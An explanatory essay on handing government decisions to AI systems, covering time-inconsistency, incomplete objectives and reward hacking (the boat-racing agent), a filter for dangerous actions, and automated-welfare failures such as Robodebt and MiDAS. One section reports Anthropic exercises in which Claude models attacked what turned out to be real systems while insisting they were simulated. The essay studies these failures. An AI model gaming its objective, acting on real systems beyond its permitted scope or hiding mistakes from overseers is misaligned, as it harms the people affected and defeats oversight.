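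If the government can commit to tax rates before people decide how much to save, its best plan is to tax both savings and earnings at 30%. People then save 70 million and earn 490 million, so the taxes raise 21 million and 147 million, for a total of 168 million.

Now suppose the government can change its mind after people have saved. The 70 million already exists, so taxing it can no longer discourage anyone from saving it. A government that wants the best for its citizens would take all of it and cut the tax on wages to about 17%, which would encourage people to work more. Everyone in this example both saves and works, so they would all be better off that year than if the government had kept its promise.

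But people can predict this, so they save nothing. The government then has to raise the whole 168 million from wages, which requires a 40% tax rate. Everyone ends up worse off than under the 30% plan, even though the government's only aim was to help them.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even under a perfectly benevolent government whose citizens are all alike. An incorruptible machine would therefore have the same problem. If its objective were to do whatever was best for citizens each year, it would take the savings, and savers would expect it to. If it calculated better than a finance minister, it would only find more cases where breaking a promise would benefit citizens.

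Kydland and Prescott give an example of the same problem: a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build, because protecting houses there costs too much. A town might announce that it will never pay for a flood wall. But once fifty families live there, a town that cares about them will build the wall, and the families know this when they buy their plots. Software that could never approve the wall might keep them away, but if some families built there anyway, it would leave them unprotected. A law against building on the flood plain would be a kinder way to get the same result.

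### Making the promise believable

People will trust a promise written into software only if they believe nobody will change the software. If the mayor can rewrite its instructions in minutes, savers will try to guess what the mayor wants. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Kydland and Prescott suggested laws that impose a delay between deciding on a policy and carrying it out. If a change to the savings tax took effect only after two years, people would have time to spend their savings before the government could take them.

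It also helps if outsiders can check that the ruler is keeping its word. Stokey discusses a central bank that can promise either to hold an exchange rate, which anyone can look up, or to limit money growth, which outsiders can judge only roughly from inflation. A bank that could bind itself would choose whichever method controlled inflation more precisely. A bank that can't may do better with the exchange rate, even if it is somewhat less precise, because everyone would notice a broken promise at once. By the same reasoning, a short public formula may be better than a well-informed language model for decisions that people have to plan around. A saver can work out next year's tax bill from a formula, but would have to guess how a model will assess the economy.

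A government could also leave the decision-maker free and change its aims instead. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the simplest version of the model that the Academy describes, doubling the weight the banker gives to inflation halves inflation and leaves unemployment the same. The right bias is therefore useful here, whereas an official's bias only did harm in the road model. So the best objective for an AI decision-maker may sometimes differ from what the public wants, though its makers would have to train it to hold that objective reliably.

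Stokey adds a less subtle reason for rules, which is that greedy, misguided or short-sighted people sometimes hold office. A rule that is hard to change limits the damage they can do, but also limits what good officials can do. She finds that a simple rule can be worth having if bad governments are likely enough. She suggests that many of the worst policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure from special interests rather than from the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

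### Rules that nobody can finish

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that simple rules such as a fixed rate of inflation or a fixed exchange rate may work worse than discretion, because they stop a government from responding to unforeseen events. In theory, a rule could state the right response to every possible event. Software could follow a rule with 10,000 conditions much more easily than a ministry could, but somebody would first have to think of the conditions.

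Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. It doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, writing more clauses costs money, and a court can't check some of the things that matter. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate, or to let a judge fill it, once they know more.

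Objectives have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to score highly by circling a few targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Human workers can fill many gaps in their contracts without being told how. Suppose a town pays a man for each box he carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in his path. He will walk around it, although his contract doesn't mention vases, because he knows that he might otherwise have to pay for it, lose his job or feel ashamed. A robot whose objective mentions only boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think a list of human values would solve this, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes contain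 medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase hardly matters. They suggest that an AI system should instead be able to consult the same laws and customs that people use to fill gaps in their contracts.

They wrote this in 2018, and language models have since learned a great deal about laws and customs from human writing. A current model would almost certainly know that it shouldn't break the vase, but Anthropic found that a model may not act on what it knows when it is concentrating on a task.

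Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on goals that are hard to measure. It explains why a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores. A teacher paid by test scores will spend less time on things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. Likewise, a town might get better roads if it gave its AI system less credit for low prices, even though prices are the easiest thing to measure.

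### Goals left out of the objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when an objective leaves out some of the things people care about. Their example is a website that ranks posts, but the same numbers can describe a town that wants smooth roads, fast journeys, safe crossings and quiet streets. The town's true welfare is the sum of its scores on all four. Its resources are limited, so the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Each extra point on any goal therefore takes more resources than the one before.

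Suppose the council puts only smooth roads and fast journeys into the AI system's objective, because they are easy to measure. These two start with a score of 1 each, and the other two start at 7. The table shows what happens as the system pursues its objective, assuming that no score can fall below zero.

| Roads and journeys (each) | Crossings and quiet (each) | Score on the objective | True welfare |
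|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does a lot of good at first because the town had neglected its roads. After 5 points, every further gain on the objective harms the town, which ends up worse off than it started. A council that tested the system for a few months might see only the early improvement. A more capable system would reach the last row of the table sooner.

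In this example, welfare can't fall below 14.1, because no score can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that without such a limit, a system that keeps pursuing a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually reduce welfare below any given level. They assumed that people lose more and more from pushing any one goal too far, and that at least one goal left out of the objective can get bad enough.

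An objective can also go wrong by giving a small reward for a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a system that can reach a valuable goal only occasionally but can stay at a step on the way there indefinitely. Suppose an AI system earns 100 points for finishing a road, which it can do about once every 50 months, for an average of 2 points a month. If its makers also give it 5 points for each month that it holds enough money to build a road, it will earn more by keeping the money and never building anything.

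Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep changing the objective. The town council should start with roads and journeys, where a given amount of effort does the most good. When all four scores reach 5, it should stop the system, since no further trade between the goals would help. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the town faster than the council can react. Without some limit on waste, the council could rule out harm only by switching the system off immediately. Another remedy is to stop the system from changing anything its objective doesn't mention, but that is hard when nobody can list everything.

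If the council can revise the system's objective every month, nobody can rely on what the system promises to do next year. The need to revise the objective conflicts less with the need to keep promises if the council changes some rules less often than others. People decide how much to save or where to build a house based on what they expect, so the rules that affect those decisions should change rarely and with plenty of notice. Few people make plans that depend on how a town weighs potholes against noise, so the council can revise those weights whenever they turn out to be wrong.

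### Holding on to a false premise

A ruler can also go wrong because it was told something false at the start. In each of the exercises that Anthropic assessed, a Claude model was instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet.

During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 came across many signs that it had reached real systems, but it kept describing them as part of an elaborate simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. What it had already read and done seems to have stopped it from recognising evidence that it could otherwise identify.

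Stronger hints made the model more likely to mention that its surroundings might be real, but didn't significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that a machine was on the public internet reliably made it abandon its plan to use that machine, and in 22% of those trials it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise covered it because the fictional company had the same name. An internal research model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points.

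An AI decision-maker could make the same kind of mistake without breaking into anything. Suppose its instructions state that the county clears every drain each autumn, but the county stopped doing so two years ago. Each time residents complain about flooding, the system might attribute it to unusually heavy rain. A human engineer might also cling to a false belief, but separate engineers in 300 towns would be unlikely to all cling to the same one.

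Anthropic's experiment also suggests a safeguard that takes little effort. A town could regularly show the complaints to a fresh copy of the system that hasn't seen the earlier decisions, and ask it whether the drains are being cleared. The copy would have no earlier decisions to defend, though it would share the system's other weaknesses.

These incidents probably exaggerate the risk in ordinary office work. The models were instructed to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. Newer models also did better, but in a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos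 5.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. The company then searched the models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. If Bihar's software had paid the wrong worker, a programmer could have looked for the faulty line of code. Even the makers of a trained model may not be able to tell why it went wrong, so they have to change the training and test whether the behaviour becomes less common.

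### Scoring the welfare of a whole society

One could try to prove in advance that a system will govern well, instead of testing its behaviour. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) attempted this in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* because they think a single terrible decision could outweigh all the benefits of an AI government.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer first define what governing well means. Each citizen rates every possible state of society, and a formula combines the ratings into one score. Suppose a town has two residents, who rate one plan at 2 and 8 and another at 4 and 5. The first plan wins if the town averages the ratings, with 5 against 4.5. The second plan wins, with about 4.5 against 4, if the town multiplies the two ratings and takes the square root, which gives more weight to the worse-off resident. The second plan also wins if only the lowest rating counts. The method works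 with a family of such formulas, so somebody has to choose one before the machine can start.

The proposal excludes the formula that counts only the lowest rating, because the system asks a random sample of citizens instead of everyone. If it asks 1,000 people in a city of 100,000, it could have a 99% chance of missing the worst-off person.

The system then adds up the scores over all future years, giving less weight to later ones. Each year counts *γ* (gamma) times as much as the year before. If *γ* is 0.9, welfare 20 years later counts about 12% as much as welfare now. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a system aligned if it always takes the action with the highest expected total.

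No real system could do this perfectly, so they define a weaker standard. A system is *probably approximately aligned* if it has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of achieving a total within a chosen distance *ε* (epsilon) of the best possible total.

### How accurate the forecasts must be

To meet this standard, the system needs a *world model*, which estimates what will happen after each action it could take. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure the error in these estimates by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For each possible outcome, it takes the true probability *p* and the estimated probability *q*, and adds up

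*p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if every estimate is exactly right, and it grows as the estimates get worse. For example, if a road has a 50% chance of flooding and the world model puts it at 60%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a probably approximately aligned system exists if, for every state of society and every action, the divergence stays below

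*ε*²(1 − *γ*)⁴ / (8Δ*W*²)

where Δ*W* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. The limit is so strict because errors build up twice. The system adds up its forecasts over many years, so small errors become larger ones, and it then acts on those totals again and again.

Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the town will accept a loss of 10% of the welfare range. The limit is then 0.1² × 0.1⁴ ÷ 8, or 0.000000125. The flood forecast in the example is more than 160,000 times this limit. The table shows how the limit changes with *γ* if the accepted loss stays at 10%.

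| *γ* | Limit on the divergence | Largest error in a 50% forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000078 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000125 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.0000000000125 | 0.00025 |

With *γ* at 0.9, the world model would have to estimate a true 50% chance at between 49.975% and 50.025%. The town would need about four million comparable winters to reach that precision from records alone. Even accepting a loss of half the welfare range would allow an error of only about 0.125 percentage points. A government that gives more weight to future generations needs more accurate forecasts.

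This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an AI system with much worse forecasts might still govern well, though this proof wouldn't guarantee it. No human government could meet the condition either. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such a system could be a society's main way of making decisions, because nobody can build accurate enough world models.

### A filter for dangerous decisions

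The proposed fallback is a filter that can be applied to any AI system, including one whose reasoning nobody understands. Citizens set a floor for future welfare. The filter allows an action only if it can show that, with high probability, good decisions afterwards could still keep expected welfare above that floor. It rules out dangerous actions and leaves the system to choose among the rest.

The filter adds a safety margin that grows with the error in its world model. Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula, if *γ* is 0.9, each percentage point of error in a 50% forecast adds 20% of the welfare range to the margin. If the error reaches about 4.5 points, the filter blocks every action, however low the floor is. The filter can therefore work with forecasts dozens of times less accurate than the full guarantee requires, but it allows fewer actions as the forecasts get worse.

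If no action passes the filter, the system stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that society is probably not in a disastrous state at that moment, but somebody still has to do urgent work, such as salting the roads before a frost. A town that used the filter would need staff who could take over at short notice. The filter would also do little to prevent ordinary waste, since overpaying for a road is unlikely to push the whole town below the floor.

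Both results depend on strong assumptions. One is that people's preferences never change, but residents who oppose closing a street to cars may like it a year later. Another is that citizens can judge whole future states of society, but a resident who can say whether the crossing outside the school feels safe could hardly rate a complete description of the country in 2040. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge both problems and suggest that later work could allow for citizens who see only part of the state of society.

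Kydland and Prescott's argument points to another problem with the world model, which assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state of society and the system's action. How much people save this year also depends on what they expect the system to do next year. A world model built from years in which the government kept its promise might forecast that people would go on saving 70 million whatever the system did. The system would then take the savings, based on a forecast that people would save as much again the following year.

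A better world model would predict how savers react to a broken promise, and that might be enough to stop the system from breaking one. But the model would have to forecast, with very little error, what millions of people expect of the system itself. It would be simpler to leave the savings tax off the list of actions the system can take. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's approach allows this, since society decides which decisions to hand over.

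## How errors come to light and a bad decision-maker is removed

No government can forecast well enough to avoid every mistake, even with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. A town that hands decisions to an AI system therefore needs a way to find out when a decision was wrong and change it.

Suppose a town's AI decision-maker orders thin asphalt for a road at the bottom of a hill because its records don't show that water collects there. Somebody has to notice the cracks next spring and connect them with the asphalt. That person has to reach an official who will listen, and the official needs the power to change the order, or to remove the AI if it keeps making mistakes like this. If each of these three steps works 70% of the time, the town corrects only about a third of the AI's errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

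### What the threat of an election does

The economist Robert Barro (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986) modelled elections as a way for voters to control politicians who would otherwise serve themselves. Suppose a mayor could steal 100,000 euros in one term, after which voters would certainly remove her. If she instead keeps her theft within a limit that voters tolerate, she has an 80% chance of winning each election, since she can still lose through bad luck. She would then serve five terms on average (1 ÷ 0.2). If the limit is slightly more than 20,000 euros a term, she gains more by staying within it than by stealing 100,000 at once. If the limit is only 10,000, staying within it would bring her 50,000 on average, so she steals the 100,000 and loses office.

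In Ferejohn's model, voters can see results, such as the state of the roads, but not how hard a politician works. So they set a standard for results and vote out anyone who falls short of it, including some who merely had bad luck. If the standard is too high, a politician who has no hope of meeting it stops trying.

Elections replace bad politicians, whether or not the threat of losing office influenced them. A town could replace an AI system in the same way, though the threat wouldn't influence a system with no wish to stay in office. Training it to want to stay seems unwise, because it would then have a reason to hide its mistakes.

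The threat of removal can still influence the people behind the system. A supplier that earns a monthly fee from 300 towns has a lot to lose, although it too might hide mistakes to protect its fees. Voters can remove the mayor who chose the system, but they judge a mayor on many things besides software.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, borrows a three-part definition of accountability: people can see what an institution does, make it justify its decisions, and impose consequences when it does badly. Logs help people see what an AI does, and a language model can at least generate justifications, but the consequences have to fall on people. Rost adds that overriding an AI authority must not require abilities that the people overriding it lack. For example, a council that had to understand the system's reasoning before switching it off might never be able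 to switch it off.

### One system and a hundred officials

Suppose a province has 100 districts, and whoever chooses the asphalt for a district has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong kind. If each district has its own official and their errors are independent, about five will get the wrong asphalt. If one system applies the same reasoning everywhere, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will.

| | 100 independent officials | One system |
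|---|---|---|
| Average number of districts wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none are wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 are wrong | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | practically zero | 5% |

The damage differs greatly in a way the average doesn't show. If the province can repair 20 bad roads a year, it can almost always keep up with the officials' mistakes. When the single system fails, 80 districts have to wait for repairs.

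Real officials' errors aren't fully independent, because they take the same courses and read the same ministry guidance. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two districts. The standard deviation of the number of wrong districts, which measures how far it typically strays from five, is

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 99*ρ*))

This is 2.2 districts if *ρ* is 0, and 21.8 if *ρ* is 1, as with the single system. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 7.2. So a ministry that makes all its officials follow one manual takes on some of the same risk, even if it doesn't use a computer.

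A shared error is also harder to recognise. If roads crack in only five of 100 districts, people there can ask what their neighbours did differently, but if they crack in all 100, there is no sound road to compare them with and everyone may blame the winter. Asking other copies of the same system for a second opinion helps little. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on checking AI in public services, compared several configurations of one model and cautions that agreement between them is not independent evidence.

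But once somebody finds a shared error, one correction fixes it everywhere, whereas a province would have to find and retrain five mistaken officials separately. The province could keep most of this advantage and still have something to compare the main system with by leaving ten districts to human engineers or to a different company's system. If the main system really is better, those ten districts will get somewhat worse roads.

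### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Australia's welfare system is an example of the harm a shared error can do. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records show what employers paid over a longer period, often the whole year. The government had long compared welfare and tax records, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand and asked employers for details if necessary.

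In 2015 the government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to automate most of this. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, subsequently investigated it. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

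The software prompted people to explain any mismatch online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the annual figure, it averaged their pay over the fortnights in the employer's period and used that average as their earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman has no work for 13 fortnights and then earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. While she is out of work, she truthfully reports no income and receives $500 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software spreads evenly over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight while she was out of work. Although she owes nothing, the software bills her for the other $450 in each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850, and adds a 10% penalty.

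Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. An expert who wrote a report for the Commission points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

People also had little chance of correcting the figures. The scheme went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017 the software had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

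### Nearly three years from complaint to correction

People noticed the error quickly. The scheme expanded to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by December newspapers were reporting many debts that were plainly wrong. The people billed knew what they had earned, so they could tell that the debts were false. That same month the country's main welfare organisation wrote to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Many people wronged by an AI decision-maker would find the error harder to detect. For example, a road firm that loses a tender doesn't know how a sound system would have ranked it.

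The government heard the complaints but did not act on them, and several checks then failed one after another:

- Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary.
- The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017. Officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 warning, and his report in April found that the scheme followed the law. Ministers then quoted the report against their critics.
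- Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled a number of debts because averaging could not prove that they existed. The department dealt with those individual cases and went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other people with the same problem could not use them.
- In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised.

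Two people then took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. But the cases led it to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's top lawyers, who advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaging alone. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

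The courts, rather than voters, stopped the Robodebt scheme's income averaging. Voters re-elected the governing coalition in May 2019, while the scheme was still running. But a new government won the 2022 election after promising a Royal Commission, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That election helped the public learn how the scheme had lasted so long.

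The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. Both findings concern deception rather than bribery, so the conduct was not corruption in the narrower sense of private gain. The scheme's software had no private interests either. It did what its designers intended, and the people who could have corrected it had reason to defend the budget savings and their own earlier statements.

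Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek a review, and for departments to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit such systems, to publish important tribunal rulings, and to make officials legally responsible for helping the Ombudsman. Publishing rulings and requiring officials to help the Ombudsman would matter even if an AI system ran the whole scheme, because the Ombudsman could not have learned from published source code what the lawyers had written in 2014.

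### The same mistake in Michigan

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. The system found fraud in over 26,000 cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). A lawyer for claimants noticed the jump, which was visible only because the state had figures from before the software. The agency could have taken the same figures as a warning.

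Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings in an early review were wrong, a figure people still often quote. The final review was larger and found a lower rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) says the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone. The agency maintains that most people whose findings were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud.

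People who had lost money because of Michigan's faulty automated unemployment insurance system sued in 2015. Seven years later, the state agreed to pay them $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022), and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. By then, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

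### Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

A common safeguard is to have a person check each decision. Albania says it will do this for public tenders, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says the act even mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

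Michigan's records give a rough idea of how much human review can achieve. The computer referred another 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the state later reversed 44% of those findings, compared with 85% of the ones the computer had made alone. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the investigators' work may not account for the whole gap. They also left thousands of wrong findings in place. A reviewer who accepts the computer's faulty method won't catch the errors it produces. Partway through the state's review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals in this group came from averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

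Experiments also give reasons to doubt that people will catch an AI system's errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got fair advice and others got advice biased against certain groups, but both groups of professionals followed the advice 55% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort.

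People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that both groups turned down correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A reviewer can therefore make a good system worse. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 decisions right. A reviewer who catches three of the five mistakes but overturns four of the correct decisions leaves six mistakes instead of five. That would help explain why, according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people working with an AI system rarely do better than the system alone.

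An exception comes from child protection in an American county, where teams of social workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave the teams access to an algorithm for some of 4,681 reports. The algorithm scored each child's risk of entering foster care from 1 to 20. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

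The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams using the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though they could not test this directly because the law did not let the algorithm decide. Most American bail judges, by contrast, did worse by overruling their algorithm. The social workers knew what went into the score, had information it left out, and had to discuss each case with colleagues.

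Reviewers' working conditions probably matter as much as their skill. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a public register of government algorithms, examined a tool that advises on benefit claims. According to the register, a caseworker always has the final say. But a participant from a civil society group pointed out that the register doesn't show caseworkers' working conditions. They may be short of time, and may have to justify any disagreement with the tool in a report that quality inspectors check. A town could remove this pressure to agree by also asking for reasons when a reviewer agrees. It could also add known errors to the caseload to measure how many its reviewers catch. Such measurements would be useful because most existing studies use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

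### Whether people must be able to follow a ruler's reasons

Some philosophers object to a machine ruler even if it makes few mistakes. John Danaher (2016) calls government by algorithm "algocracy" and argues that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, meaning the government's right to make them. On this view, people should be able to take part in the decisions that bind them and understand the reasons for them. People can do neither if nobody can follow the system's reasoning.

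Rost collects several related arguments. The philosopher David Estlund holds that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know which medicine a patient needs but has no right to force the patient to take it. Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if they never use it. By that standard, even a kind and competent machine would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

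Human rulers are hard to understand too. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, applies Demsetz's objection to comparing real arrangements with ideal ones to demands for human oversight of AI. Zhang adds that human brains are black boxes and that people are good at inventing respectable reasons for what they have done. The Australian officials' explanation to the Ombudsman supports this point.

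Still, investigators eventually found out what was behind that explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses and went through thousands of documents. An auditor could test a copy of an AI system far more thoroughly, but couldn't assume that the reasons the system gives are the ones that produced its decision.

People may not need to follow the reasoning if they can judge the results. Rost cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by deciding for themselves. They can learn whether they do better from the authority's record, provided they can assess it independently. Residents can judge a road contractor's work after a few winters, but they could hardly judge a system that ran the whole economy, since they would never see how the alternatives would have turned out.

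Democracies already let central banks and courts make decisions that most voters can't follow in detail. Rost argues that this is acceptable because elected bodies can monitor those institutions and take the power back. Rost fears that a system far more capable than its overseers would weaken both safeguards. The danger is much smaller with software that ranks road tenders, because a council can compare its ranking with an engineer's and switch the software off.

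Supporters of AI officials can also point out that a faulty software update is easier to reverse than a bad appointment. A town can restore last month's version in minutes and use a complete record of decisions to find everyone the faulty version affected. But restoring the old version doesn't return a house that a family lost because of the error, and it doesn't help if the old version had the same fault.
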